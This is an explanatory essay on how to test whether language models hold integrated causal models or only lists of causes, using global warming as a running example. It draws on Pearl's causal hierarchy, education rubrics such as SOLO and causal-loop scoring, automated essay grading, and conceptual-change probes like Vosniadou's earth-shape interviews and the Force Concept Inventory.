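# Testing whether AI systems hold integrated causal models or only lists of factors

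## What separates a causal model from a list of causes

A causal model describes how the parts of a system affect one another, and it is used mainly for prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), a causal model has consequences for which parts of the system vary together, what happens when someone changes a part from outside, and what would have happened if some part had been different.

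An integrated causal model is a connected set of cause-and-effect links that its holder can use to predict what follows when any part changes. A factor list is a set of correct causes with no account of how they act on one another or on the outcome. For example, a student who has revised for an exam may be able to name every accepted cause of global warming, but have no idea how one leads to another.

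The same gap may exist in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can name the causes of most well-documented events, but researchers disagree about whether their answers come from anything like an integrated causal model. A test that distinguishes the two kinds of knowledge in students may not do so in an AI system.

### Two answers that name the same causes

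Suppose a teacher asks why the Earth has warmed in recent decades. One student writes:

> Global warming has several causes. These include burning fossil fuels, carbon dioxide, and heat trapped in the atmosphere.

Another writes:

> Burning fossil fuels releases carbon dioxide. The extra carbon dioxide slows the escape of heat to space, so more heat stays on Earth and the temperature rises.

A marker who checks only which causes are mentioned gives both students the same mark. Only the second student has stated causal links, which are statements that one thing brings about or changes another. That student has also joined the links into a causal chain, where the effect of one link is the cause of the next. Education researchers have scored real student essays on this topic for that difference.

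Scientists have measured every step of the chain. The Global Carbon Budget is a yearly account by a large group of research institutions. Its *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* projects 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2026 and puts the concentration in the air at 54% above its pre-industrial level. The World Meteorological Organization's release *Earth's climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026) reports that the gap between the energy reaching the Earth and the energy leaving it hit a new high in 2025. The surface that year was about 1.43 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average.

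With one part changed, the world still burns fuel at the present rate, but equipment on every chimney and exhaust pipe captures all the carbon dioxide. What happens to the temperature?

Suppose people keep burning fossil fuels but none of the carbon dioxide reaches the air. A student who knows that burning warms the planet through carbon dioxide can work out that further burning should add almost nothing to the warming. A student who has only a list of causes, with burning fossil fuels and carbon dioxide as separate items, might reasonably guess that warming would continue at a slower pace, because one of its causes is still at work. The list doesn't rule out that guess, because it is equally consistent with burning acting through carbon dioxide and with burning and carbon dioxide each heating the planet separately.

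Burning a fuel also warms the planet directly, through the heat of the fire. *Time scales and ratios of climate forcing* compares this heat with the heat retained by the carbon dioxide the fuel releases, and finds that the retained heat is greater within two months. Over the gas's long life in the atmosphere, the ratio passes 100,000 to 1. Capturing the gas would therefore remove nearly all of the warming effect of burning the fuel.

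A fuller model includes the carbon dioxide that deforestation and other land-use changes would still release, about 5.1 billion tonnes a year according to the Global Carbon Budget, and the heat trapped by methane and nitrous oxide. The temperature would not drop back quickly, because the carbon dioxide already in the air would keep trapping heat. The Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026) describes research suggesting that cooling would be slow at best even if people balanced all their greenhouse gas emissions with removals, which goes well beyond capturing the carbon dioxide from fuel.

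Many people accept that humans are warming the planet without being able to explain how. In *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, Ranney and Clark surveyed 270 park visitors and community college students in San Diego. While 77% accepted that human activity was a significant cause of warming, only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat when asked to explain how warming works. Most (74%) wrongly named ozone loss as a major cause. Nobody gave what Ranney and Clark regard as the core of the mechanism: sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, the Earth turns it into infrared light, and greenhouse gases absorb the infrared on its way out.

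By that standard, the second student's answer is also incomplete, because "slows the escape of heat" leaves out the step about infrared light. Nearly every causal link contains a chain of smaller ones, so a test of causal understanding has to specify how much detail an answer needs.

### Graphs, equations and interventions

Researchers who study causation have made these ideas exact. The simplest tool is the causal graph, a diagram with variables as points and causal links as arrows. For the warming example:

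fuel burned → carbon dioxide released → heat trapped → temperature

An arrow marks a direct cause, one whose influence does not pass through any other variable in the diagram. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables the diagram includes. If carbon dioxide were left out, fuel burning would become a direct cause of trapped heat. Leaving out an arrow also means assuming that there is no direct influence. Anyone who draws the diagram above, with no arrow from fuel to temperature, is treating the heat of combustion as negligible.

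A graph shows which causes each variable has, but not how the variable depends on them. For example, global fossil emissions look set to fall by 0.4% in 2026, but that would not make the planet trap less heat. Carbon dioxide accumulates, so a slightly smaller yearly release still adds to the total in the air. A person who knew only the arrows might expect the planet to trap less heat, on the assumption that less of a cause means less of its effect.

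A structural causal model supplies that. It contains an equation for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes plus a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. Write $F$ for fuel burned in a year, $C$ for the carbon dioxide that this burning releases into the air, $H$ for the heat trapped and $T$ for the temperature:

$$F \leftarrow U_F, \quad C \leftarrow f_C(F, U_C), \quad H \leftarrow f_H(C, U_H), \quad T \leftarrow f_T(H, U_T)$$

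The $U$ terms are the noise. $U_T$ would include El Niño and La Niña, the Pacific weather patterns that make individual years warmer or cooler, and $U_H$ would include the greenhouse gases already in the air. The fact that these gases accumulate belongs in $f_H$, which has to add this year's release to the existing stock.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define a causal model as a set of background variables $U$, modelled variables $V$, functions $F$ (here the set of equations, not the fuel in the example), and a probability distribution $P(U)$ over the background variables. Some definitions, such as the one in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026), require the background variables to be independent of one another. Bareinboim and colleagues allow them to be dependent, which makes room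 for hidden common causes.

An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside. In the equations, this means replacing the variable's own equation with a constant and leaving the others unchanged. The capture question is the intervention $C \leftarrow 0$. Fuel burning keeps its old value because changes run only forward along the arrows, and the new values of $H$ and $T$ can be calculated from their equations.

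Setting a value is different from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry illustrates this with a gas grill, where the knob controls the gas and the gas controls the flame. Someone who sees a low flame can infer that the knob is probably on low. But if they produce the low flame by other means, such as kerosene and a match, it tells them nothing about the knob, even though the meat still comes out rare.

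A counterfactual is a question about what would have happened if something had been different. To answer it with a structural causal model, one keeps only the background conditions that fit what actually happened, replaces the equation for the variable being changed, and recomputes the outcome under those conditions.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* summarizes. The headache and disease questions below are his.

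| Level | Notation | Pearl's example | Warming example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association (seeing) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Are years of high fuel use usually warmer years? |
| Intervention (doing) | $P(Y \mid do(X))$ | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | If we capture all the carbon dioxide from fuel, will warming continue? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | $P(Y_x \mid x', y')$ | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | Would 2024 have been a record year if fuel use had stopped growing in 1990? |

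$P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of $Y$ given that one observes $X$. The $do$ in the intervention row marks a value that someone has imposed. The counterfactual expression is the probability that $Y$ would have occurred had $X$ been $x$, given that $X$ was actually $x'$ and the outcome was $y'$. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* notes that intervention questions are usually about the future and counterfactual questions about the past.

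Answers at different levels can conflict, even for a single system. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an invented drug for a disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. The drug helps those patients and harms everyone else. Doctors tend to give it to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this population.

- Seeing: 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not.
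- Doing: if officials gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive. If they gave it to no one, 40% would.
- Imagining: among the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived had they taken the drug.

Anyone who relied on the hospital records would recommend a drug that kills more people than it saves. The records are accurate, but they reflect who received the drug as well as what it does.

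Bareinboim and colleagues also prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level leave some questions at higher levels unsettled. Records of what happened do not determine what an intervention would do, and experiments do not determine counterfactuals. To answer these questions, a reasoner also needs some knowledge of the causal structure, such as a graph.

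A test of only association questions cannot show whether a system has a causal model, however difficult the questions are, because a good table of statistics would be enough to pass it. Intervention and counterfactual questions are better candidates because a person who hasn't seen the question before can often answer it only by reasoning through the causal links.

### Why recall and understanding are hard to tell apart

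Language models may be able to answer correctly without following the causal links themselves. Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing, then usually train it further to answer questions. That writing includes textbook accounts of the greenhouse effect and long arguments about carbon capture, and may well include the capture question and its answer. A correct reply could therefore come from following the links or from reproducing what someone else wrote after following them.

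The theorem about levels concerns data that a system generates, such as temperature readings or hospital records. Human writing also contains the results of experiments and people's considered opinions about what would have happened otherwise, so a language model can learn from material at all three levels. The theorem therefore does not settle whether the model has learned the causal structure or only the sentences that describe it.

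Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, describe this difficulty in benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical question about smoking and cancer has a causal structure but also uses very familiar words. A high score is equally consistent with the language model reasoning over the structure and with it having absorbed what people commonly say about smoking.

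Testing specialists would call this a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the ability it is taken to measure. It depends on who is taking the test. If a fourteen-year-old who has never heard of carbon capture gets the capture question right, that is fairly good evidence of a working causal chain. The same answer from a system trained on thousands of pages about carbon capture is weaker evidence. Scores can also understate ability. Some of the park visitors in Ranney and Clark's survey may have known more than they bothered to write down.

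One threat to construct validity is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a language model's training data. Outsiders often cannot check for it, because most leading developers do not publish that data. Writing new questions helps with contamination but leaves a broader problem, which is that textbooks may already describe the causal chain being tested, as they do for global warming.

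Researchers hold three main views on whether a language model's correct causal answers come from an integrated causal model, and on what test could show that. Some think that correct answers are themselves evidence of a causal model if they are reliable across many kinds of causal question. Others think that language models repeat causal statements from their training data and have no causal model. A third view is that language models hold many local causal rules, each usable in its own area, which do not join up into a single model.

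## How education researchers grade linking separately from naming

Teachers had to tell recall from understanding long before language models existed. Education researchers usually grade the two separately, using a rubric, a scale that tells a grader which features of an answer earn which level. A rubric for causal understanding covers both which causes a student names and how the student connects them.

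### The SOLO taxonomy

A widely used scale of this kind is the SOLO taxonomy, short for Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome. The Australian academics John Biggs and Kevin Collis published it in 1982, after analysing how students organised their written answers. Researchers have since applied it to subjects as different as poetry and economics. It has five levels:

1. Prestructural: the student misses the point of the question.
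2. Unistructural: the student makes one relevant point.
3. Multistructural: the student makes several relevant points but does not connect them.
4. Relational: the student connects the points, so that together they answer the question.
5. Extended abstract: the student carries the connected whole beyond the case in hand, for example by stating a general rule.

A student moves from a unistructural answer to a multistructural one by knowing more. Moving from multistructural to relational is a different kind of progress, because a student could do it without adding anything to the list. Hattie and Brown, in a 2004 report for the New Zealand school-testing project asTTle, quote a description of this step as integrating what one knows into "a coherent system wherein the parts are inter-related". In these terms, a factor list is multistructural and a causal chain is relational.

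The report includes a puzzle about a row of matchstick houses. One house takes five sticks, two take nine and three take 13, because neighbours share a wall. A pupil can find the number for three houses by counting the sticks in the picture, which is unistructural. Counting the sticks in 52 houses would take more work but wouldn't require deeper understanding. For a relational question, the teacher gives the total for 52 houses, 209, and asks for the total for 53, so the pupil has to notice that each new house adds four sticks. A pupil who writes the rule for any number of houses, $S = 4H + 1$, has reached the extended abstract level.

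A relational answer can be wrong. asTTle illustrates this level with a pupil's explanation that it gets dark at night because the sun goes round the Earth and spends 12 hours on each side. The astronomy is false, but the pupil has linked the sun's position to both day and night. A high SOLO level is therefore evidence that someone has connected their ideas, but a grader has to check separately whether the connections are true.

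Graders agree on SOLO levels fairly well. When Biggs and Collis had two judges sort answers to history questions, the judges chose the same level 79% of the time and were one level apart in another 11%. Sorting questions is harder. Thirty teachers who classified 19 multiple-choice questions by the level of thinking each would need got the exact level 60% of the time, partly because the same question can need different thinking from different pupils. "Explain how a planet's distance from the sun and its temperature are related" is a relational question for a pupil who has to work it out from a diagram, but a memory question for one whose teacher said last week that distant planets are colder.

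SOLO is also limited as a test of causal knowledge because any sort of connection counts. In one of the report's examples, children hear that Goldilocks ate the baby bear's food, broke his chair and slept in his bed, and then say what kind of person she is. A child who answers "naughty" has connected three facts, which is relational, but hasn't said that anything caused anything else.

### Rubrics for mechanisms

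Chemistry and biology educators have built narrower rubrics for what they call causal mechanistic reasoning, which means explaining an event by what its smaller parts do. The student goes down a level in scale, for example from a protein to its atoms, works out how the things at that level behave and interact, and shows how this behaviour produces the event.

Noyes, Carlson and colleagues, in *A Deep Look into Designing a Task and Coding Scheme*, built such a rubric for a question about why a magnesium ion binds to a protein. Students look at two versions of the place where the ion attaches, choose the one that would hold it better, and explain their choice. The ion has a positive charge. One version has more oxygen atoms with a slight negative charge, so it attracts the ion more strongly. A grader marks three ideas as present or absent:

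- opposite charges attract each other;
- atoms or groups in the binding site are negative or polar;
- one site has more of these negative parts and so attracts the ion more strongly.

An answer with all three is fully causal mechanistic, an answer with one or two is partially so, and an answer with none is not. Two graders scored 181 answers, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.86 or higher. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrects for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

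A student the researchers call Wayne correctly explained that the positive magnesium is drawn to the slightly negative oxygen. He then picked the wrong binding site, reasoning that it had more room. If he had been asked only why magnesium binds, his answer would have looked complete. Comparing two sites required him to make a prediction from charge, but he based it on space instead.

The researchers tried several less effective versions of the question before this one. The first used glucose as the binding molecule and asked students to draw the charges on it before explaining the attraction. All 40 students whose answers the team analysed mentioned charge, but only 19 used it to explain why the molecules attract. Another 14 just called the force hydrogen bonding, which is an attraction between a slightly positive hydrogen atom and a slightly negative atom such as oxygen. One of them wrote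 that glucose would bind to a particular site "because glucose can form hydrogen bonds with the oxygen". She had drawn suitable charges on that site, but also on a part of the protein that has almost none. The researchers couldn't tell whether she understood the attraction or had memorised where hydrogen bonds occur.

A student can give the correct name of a mechanism, such as "hydrogen bonding," without knowing how the mechanism works. Although the name sounds like an explanation, it is no better evidence of understanding than a correct item on a factor list.

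When the researchers removed the instruction to draw charges, only one of 20 molecular biology students mentioned charge, and 13 named the bond without mentioning charge or polarity. Most of the 20 organic chemistry students treated the binding as a chemical reaction, which their course had trained them to look for. When the researchers replaced glucose with magnesium, "hydrogen bonding" no longer worked as a stock answer, and 16 of 29 general chemistry students explained the binding by charge. These groups are small and came from different courses, so the change of molecule may not account for all of the difference. A student who leaves out a link may also know it but not realise that the teacher wants it.

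*Arrows on the Page Are Not a Good Gauge (2020)* describes a similar problem in organic chemistry, where students draw curved arrows to show how electrons move in a reaction. Over three years, the researchers asked students to explain simple substitution reactions, in which one group of atoms replaces another. They had to word and structure the question carefully to get causal explanations at all. At the end of the year, students from a redesigned course that emphasised causal explanations were more likely to give one than students from a traditional course.

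The magnesium rubric is still a checklist in one respect, because graders set the overall grade by counting ideas and don't score whether the student has connected them. Each idea does have some causal content, so students get no credit for just naming a bond.

### Rubrics for causal diagrams

Another approach is to have students draw the links. Kastens, Wakeland and Shipley (2024), in *Developing and Field-testing a Rubric for Evaluating Students' Causal Loop Diagrams*, did this for feedback loops, which are causal chains that return to their starting point. For instance, participants read a newspaper passage about air conditioning and drew a loop in which higher temperatures lead to more air conditioning, more greenhouse gas emissions and still higher temperatures. A label on each arrow shows whether the two variables move in the same or opposite directions.

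Graders score six things, usually as 1, 3 or 5:

| Part | What earns the full score |
| --- | --- |
| Nodes | Each is something that can rise or fall, with no direction built in |
| Arrows | Each has a correct label, and there are enough of them for the purpose |
| Written account of the links | The student goes all the way round the loop, saying how each change leads to the next |
| Match with the real system | Every link exists, or plausibly could |
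| The loop | The arrows form a closed circuit with the right overall label |
| Wider effect | The student explains what the loop does to the larger system around it |

The rule about nodes lets students apply a diagram to more than one event. If a student labels a node "air temperature" instead of "air temperature rises", the same diagram can also be used to work out what happens when the air cools, as it did when ice spread almost to the equator in the distant past.

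Kastens and colleagues require a written account as well as a diagram because a diagram alone mainly shows whether the student has learned to draw one. Someone with little knowledge of the subject can grade the nodes, arrows, written steps and shape of the loop, but a specialist has to judge whether the links are real and what the loop does to the wider system.

The test-takers also had the most trouble with those parts. Four geoscientists drew two diagrams each and averaged 4.6 out of 5 on nodes but 2.8 on the wider effect. Among 17 psychology undergraduates, the match with the real system was notably weak. One geoscientist linked air conditioning directly to greenhouse gases without saying how one produces the other. Another put electricity use between them and added a second route through refrigerant leaks. A closed, correctly labelled loop can still leave out much of what happens, and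 the researchers concede that their rubric gives little credit for the extra route.

### Concepts and connections in 178 essays

The most detailed attempt to separate naming from linking in students' writing about global warming is a 2017 study that combined methods from cognitive science and artificial intelligence. Researchers analysed essays by 178 middle and high school students, who had to explain how and why recent global temperatures differ from those of the past.

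The students worked from seven documents. Five were short texts about the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle, fossil fuels as an energy source, radiation from the sun, and past ice ages. Another was a graph of carbon dioxide over the last 400,000 years, and the last was a text with graphs of global temperature. The team had first drawn up a causal model of recent warming, then put together documents that covered it. No single document contained the whole model or answered the essay question, so students had to combine information from several to explain the warming.

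Graders compared each essay with the expert model and counted concepts and connections separately. The average student mentioned 4.4 concepts from the model, but only 1.35 of the five that bear most directly on recent warming. The average number of explicit connections was 1.7. In a second round, they looked for causal chains that ended in the rise in temperature. The average essay had 0.7 chains with at least one step between the starting cause and the temperature rise.

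From this second scoring the team placed every essay at one of five levels:

| Level | What the essay contains | Students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No core content | None of the relevant elements | 8 |
| No causal chains | Relevant elements, but no explicit connection to the rise in temperature | 32 |
| No intervening factors | At least one element connected directly to the rise in temperature, with no steps in between | 38 |
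| Simple intervening factor | Only one chain: more factories, vehicles and technology, so more fossil fuel use, so higher temperatures | 14 |
| Advanced intervening factor | At least one other chain with a step in between | 86 |

The chain from factories to fossil fuels has its own level because the documents stated each of its links, so a student could copy it. For the other chains, students had to make some of the connections themselves.

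Many students at the "no intervening factors" level wrote, as three separate claims, that fossil fuel use, carbon dioxide and trapped heat each raise temperatures. Each claim is a causal link, so these answers are more than lists of factors. But a student with only those three links could not work out what would happen if equipment captured all the carbon dioxide from burning fuel, because none of the links connects fuel use to carbon dioxide.

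Three invented answers show how the scale works. The first student writes:

> There is more carbon dioxide in the air than there used to be. People burn a lot of fossil fuels. Many forests have gone.

This is "no causal chains". Everything in it is true and relevant, but the student never says that any of it affects the temperature. The second writes:

> Burning fossil fuels makes the Earth warmer. Carbon dioxide makes it warmer too, and so does cutting down forests.

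This is "no intervening factors", because each cause goes straight to the outcome. The third writes:

> When people cut down forests, more carbon dioxide stays in the air. The carbon dioxide traps heat, so the Earth gets warmer.

This explanation reaches the top level, "advanced intervening factor", although the student has left out fossil fuels, the largest source of the extra carbon dioxide. The level measures the best-developed part of an explanation, so one good chain is enough. To know how much of the subject a student has covered, a teacher also needs the concept count.

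A few words can also move an answer up the scale without showing any more understanding. If the first student had opened with "Global warming has several causes", a grader could reasonably decide that the word "causes" connects every item to the outcome, and raise the answer to "no intervening factors". Reaching the top level from there is harder, because the student has to say which cause acts through which.

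After the essays, the team collected the documents and gave the students a separate test of 18 statements. The students had to decide whether each statement followed from what they had read. One false statement was that burning more fossil fuel lets more heat escape into space. Most of the useful information in the documents was spread out, so students who had connected it should have found the test easier.

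The number of key concepts and the number of connections together explained 33% of the variance in test scores, and both contributed. Longer essays were also associated with higher test scores, but length explained no additional variance once the team accounted for concepts and connections.

Counting the elements and links along chains to the outcome explained less of the variance, at 20%. The team attributes this to the test, which covered individual relationships from across the expert model. A student might understand many of them without writing out how each one leads to higher temperatures.

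Researchers found a similar pattern when they sorted essays on coral bleaching into four levels. Students at the lowest level averaged 32% on a multiple-choice test, those at the two middle levels averaged 47% and 52%, and those at the highest averaged 63%.

### What machines count

Grading essays for causal structure takes trained readers a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. The 2017 team tested several methods on the same 178 essays.

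One was latent semantic analysis, a technique that represents each text as a list of numbers based on which words tend to occur together. The similarity of two texts $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The team combined the two best student essays into an ideal essay and measured how similar every other essay was to it. Similarity explained 16% of the variance in test scores. But the calculation doesn't represent causal links, so an essay with the right vocabulary will score well even if its author reverses causes and effects.

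The program Coh-Metrix comes closer to measuring causal links by counting causal verbs and connecting words. However, it counted the verbs in "this makes sense" and "we need to change our way of life", though neither phrase states a cause of warming. It also missed verbs such as "traps" and "melts", which the students used to state real links. The ideal essay, the best explanation the team could assemble, scored 59 on this count, only slightly above the average of 53 for all the essays.

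The team also trained its own system to find the links. The first stage moved through each essay seven words at a time, looking for the concepts that human graders had marked. The second stage used the results to decide which concepts the student had connected. The system found 71% of the concepts, averaged across types, but only 40% of the connections. Students often put a cause in one sentence and its effect in another, joined by a vague word like "this", which human graders could follow but the system couldn't.

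| Measure | Variance in test scores explained |
| --- | --- |
| Key concepts and connections, counted by people | 33% |
| Elements and links in chains, counted by people | 20% |
| Similarity to the ideal essay | 16% |
| Causal words, cohesion and range of vocabulary | 10% |
| All automatic measures combined | 25% |

The automatic measures together predicted test scores better than the human count of chains did. Yet among the outputs of the team's own system, only the number of concepts, not the number of connections, improved the prediction. The automatic measures were predicting students' understanding mostly from what they mentioned and how they wrote. This works because students who understand more also tend to mention more of the right things, but it doesn't measure linking. A student who learned to write in the right style could score well without connecting anything.

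Researchers often don't ask language models to grade links directly, although these models can follow a vague "this" from one sentence to the next far better than these older programs. For example, *Large Language Model and Traditional Machine Learning Scoring of Evolutionary Explanations (2025)* compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with EvoGrader, an older single-purpose program. Both scored 1,000 answers to the ACORNS questions, in which students explain how a trait evolved. They marked each answer for the presence or absence of nine concepts: six scientific ideas, such as variation and heritability, and three misconceptions.

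Out of 9,000 scores, GPT-4o got 703 wrong and EvoGrader got 160 wrong. EvoGrader drew on 10,270 answers that people had already scored, while GPT-4o had only a short instruction and the text of the rubric. Language models have improved a great deal since, so the gap is a poor guide to what current ones can do. A more lasting limitation is that none of the scoring scheme's nine scores is for a link between concepts. EvoGrader treats an answer as a "bag of words", recording which words occur and ignoring their order. It could match human graders closely because they too were deciding only whether each concept was present.

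Some evidence suggests that language models have trouble grading unconnected answers. Computing education researchers had GPT-4o write and classify programming answers by SOLO level, and found that it did well on relational answers but struggled with multistructural ones.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Grading in Science Education through LLM-Driven Causal Reasoning*, made links the thing to be scored. Their system has a language model turn the question and the teacher's rubric into a causal graph of the expected answer, and adds links from pupils' best answers. The language model then draws a graph of each pupil's answer. If $E^*$ is the set of expected links and $E_i$ the set found in pupil $i$'s answer, the basic score is the share of expected links that the pupil included:

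$$S_i = \frac{|E_i \cap E^*|}{|E^*|}$$

The system combines this with information from the pupil's text, drawing and handwriting to predict a grade from 0 to 3. It also lowers the score of answers that have few of the expected links and closely resemble past low-scoring ones, to stop pupils from gaining marks with stock phrases.

The researchers tested the system on 1,427 responses from elementary school pupils to two questions. The harder question was how squirrels might adapt over a million years if their land flooded. On that question, the full system matched the teacher-based grade 61.2% of the time. Removing the causal graph lowered this to 51.0%, a bigger drop than removing any other component caused.

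The easier question was how deforestation affects squirrels. Most pupils drew felled trees and wrote something like "die". A basic image classifier that could not interpret the words matched the teachers' grades 76.5% of the time, compared with 61.0% for GPT-4o alone. The classifier relied on a shortcut, a surface pattern that gives the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require. A grading system can therefore agree often with teachers without any access to the pupil's reasoning.

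Scoring an answer by the share of expected links it includes also has a weakness, because the score doesn't depend on whether those links connect. Suppose the four expected links are fuel burning to carbon dioxide, deforestation to carbon dioxide, carbon dioxide to trapped heat, and trapped heat to temperature. A pupil who gives the first and third has a chain from fuel burning to trapped heat, while one who gives the first and fourth has two unconnected links, but both score one half.

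A more basic worry is that a language model trained on a great deal of text about squirrels and floods may fill in a link that a child only hinted at. The graph would then reflect the model's training as well as the child's understanding. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that graphs drawn by language models are prone to inconsistencies and suggest that teachers could review them.

### Why these grades mean something for students

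Graders use a rubric to score what a student wrote, but any integrated causal model is in the student's head. Perfect agreement between two graders shows only that they read the essay the same way. To support the claim that well-linked essays come from well-linked understanding, researchers check whether the students who write them also do better on another measure of understanding.

In the global warming study, students wrote their essays with the documents in front of them, and on average about a third of their sentences were close copies of sentences in the documents. They took the test after handing the documents back, and had to judge statements that often combined information from several of them, so copying a sentence would not have helped much. Students who made more connections in their essays also did better on the test, which suggests that many of them had connected the ideas for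 themselves.

However, the team based the test and the rubric on the same expert model, so some of the agreement between them may reflect a shared view of which relationships matter. General ability could also explain the agreement, since strong readers are likely to write better essays and do better on tests regardless of how well they understand the climate. The two counts also left two-thirds of the variance in test scores unexplained, so an essay is only a rough guide to what any one student knows.

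An experiment with essays on coral bleaching offers a different kind of support. Researchers randomly chose some college students to receive feedback on their first drafts, based on levels much like those in the global warming study, and told the others only to revise. The feedback led students to write longer causal chains and more complete answers. It particularly helped those with weak first drafts, who improved their explanations and learned more from the exercise. If the levels tracked only writing style or general ability, there would be less reason to expect feedback based on them to improve learning.

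These results come from particular students doing a particular task, and the relationships can reverse when the task changes. In the global warming essays, more causal language went with better scores on the test of understanding, but in earlier research on persuasive essays, expert readers tended to give lower ratings to essays with more causal language.

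## How conceptual-change probes look behind a correct answer

A rubric can only grade what a student writes, so its results depend heavily on the question. Some education researchers have therefore worked on the questions. A conceptual-change probe is a question that reveals which underlying idea, right or wrong, produces a learner's answers.

Conceptual change means replacing or reorganising existing ideas rather than adding facts to them. Children reach school with ideas about the physical world that they have worked out from experience and that serve them well. The ground looks flat, and treating it as flat works for walking to school. A toy cart stops soon after the child stops pushing it, so motion seems to need a push. When a teacher says that the earth is a ball, the child can learn the sentence without giving up any of these ideas.

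Vosniadou (1989), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Observational Astronomy*, describes how the child then relates the new fact to the old idea. At first the child memorises the fact but keeps it separate from the old idea, and still uses the old idea to answer any unfamiliar question. Later the child notices that the two conflict and reinterprets the fact to fit the old idea. Eventually the child can use the scientific idea to answer new questions, but may keep the old one too.

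### Questions about the edge of the earth

The best-known probes are about the shape of the earth. Vosniadou and Brewer (1992), in *Mental models of the earth*, put them to American children in the first, third and fifth grades. Some questions were factual, such as "What is the shape of the earth?", which a child can answer by repeating what an adult has said. Others were what Vosniadou calls generative questions, which the children had probably never encountered, such as whether a person who walked in a straight line for many days would ever reach the edge of the earth. A child who pictures a ball can work out that the walker would return to the start without reaching an edge, while a child who pictures flat ground should expect an edge.

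All but one of the first graders said that the earth was "round" or "a circle". Yet 60% of them also said that it had an edge, as did 20% of the third graders. Their answers about gravity were similarly inconsistent. Only 30% of first graders thought that a man at the bottom of the earth would fall off, but 75% said that a ball he dropped would fall away from the earth.

The children's answers about day and night are the closest parallel to the difference between a factor list and an integrated causal model. Every fifth grader knew that the earth moves, but only 70% used its movement to explain why night follows day. The others knew that the earth moves but had not linked this to one of its most familiar effects.

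Many children gave answers that fitted neither a ball nor flat ground. In *On the Nature of Children's Naive Knowledge*, Vosniadou gives the example of Veronica, a third grader whose answers sounded right at first. She said that the earth was round like a ball, that nobody could walk to its edge, and that people at the bottom would not fall off. When the interviewer asked why they wouldn't fall, Veronica explained that people live inside the ball, in the middle.

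To find out whether such children were using one picture throughout, the researchers listed the possible pictures and worked out how a child who held each one would answer every question. For example, a child who thinks the earth is a disc should say that it has an edge, that people can fall off, that they live only on top, and that something holds the earth up. The researchers then matched each child's answers against these lists. They allowed one answer that didn't fit, provided it was not on a question that defined the picture. An early count of 60 children came out as follows:

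| What the child appeared to believe | Children |
| --- | --- |
| The earth is a ball with people living all round it | 20 |
| Probably the same, but with two or three answers that did not fit | 10 |
| The earth is a ball and people live on flat ground inside it | 10 |
| There are two earths, a flat one underfoot and a round one in the sky | 9 |
| The earth is a flat disc | 1 |
| The earth is a flat rectangle | 1 |
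| No single picture | 9 |

Vosniadou counts 51 of the 60 children as consistent. Ten of those are the doubtful cases in the second row, so 41 met the strict rule.

The wrong answers are the most informative results. No adult had told Veronica that people live inside the earth, so she can't have been repeating it. She had apparently combined what adults say about the earth with her own belief that people need flat ground. Vosniadou and Brewer call a combination like this a synthetic model. By contrast, the correct answer "round" could come from understanding or from memory. The method relies on the child not having heard an answer to the generative question, which is much harder to ensure with a language model.

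In a later paper, *Mental Models of the Day/Night Cycle*, Vosniadou and Brewer (1994) define a mental model as a representation whose structure matches the thing it represents, and which a person can "run in the mind's eye" to predict what will happen. That is close to an integrated causal model, except that a mental model can be false. Veronica could use hers to make predictions even though it was wrong about the earth.

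### Wrong options that match common ideas

The astronomy interviews drew on a questionnaire of 207 questions, too many for a teacher to give to a whole class. A concept inventory is a faster probe, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options are common misconceptions. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced the best-known example, a test of basic mechanics in which each question makes the student choose between Newton's physics and commonsense alternatives. An accompanying table lists 28 misconceptions and the wrong options that suggest each one.

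Several of these options come from the belief in impetus, a supply of force that a moving object carries and that keeps it going. Hestenes and colleagues compare it to the fuel in a car. When someone throws a ball straight up, a student who believes in impetus will say that the force of the throw travels with the ball and gradually runs out, and that gravity then takes over. In Newton's physics, the throw stops acting once the ball leaves the hand. The only forces on the ball are then gravity and a little air resistance, and it keeps rising until they stop it.

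Impetus is a reasonable theory. It explains why balls slow down and why harder throws go further, and serious thinkers held versions of it for centuries. It also leads to definite predictions in other situations. For example, some students expect a ball that leaves a curved track to keep curving, as if it had stored the circular motion, whereas Newton's physics predicts that it will go straight.

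A consistent pattern of wrong options is informative because guessing rarely produces one. Suppose four questions each have five options, one of which fits the impetus idea. A student who guesses at random will choose the impetus option on all four with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{5}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{625}$$

A student who repeatedly chooses the same kind of option almost certainly has some reason for preferring it. A single answer is much weaker evidence, and Hestenes and colleagues warn against giving it much weight, because students sometimes choose the Newtonian answer without understanding Newton's theory, or understand the theory and still slip. They argue that only someone who thinks in Newton's terms will choose his answers consistently, and that a teacher can usually learn more from errors than from correct choices.

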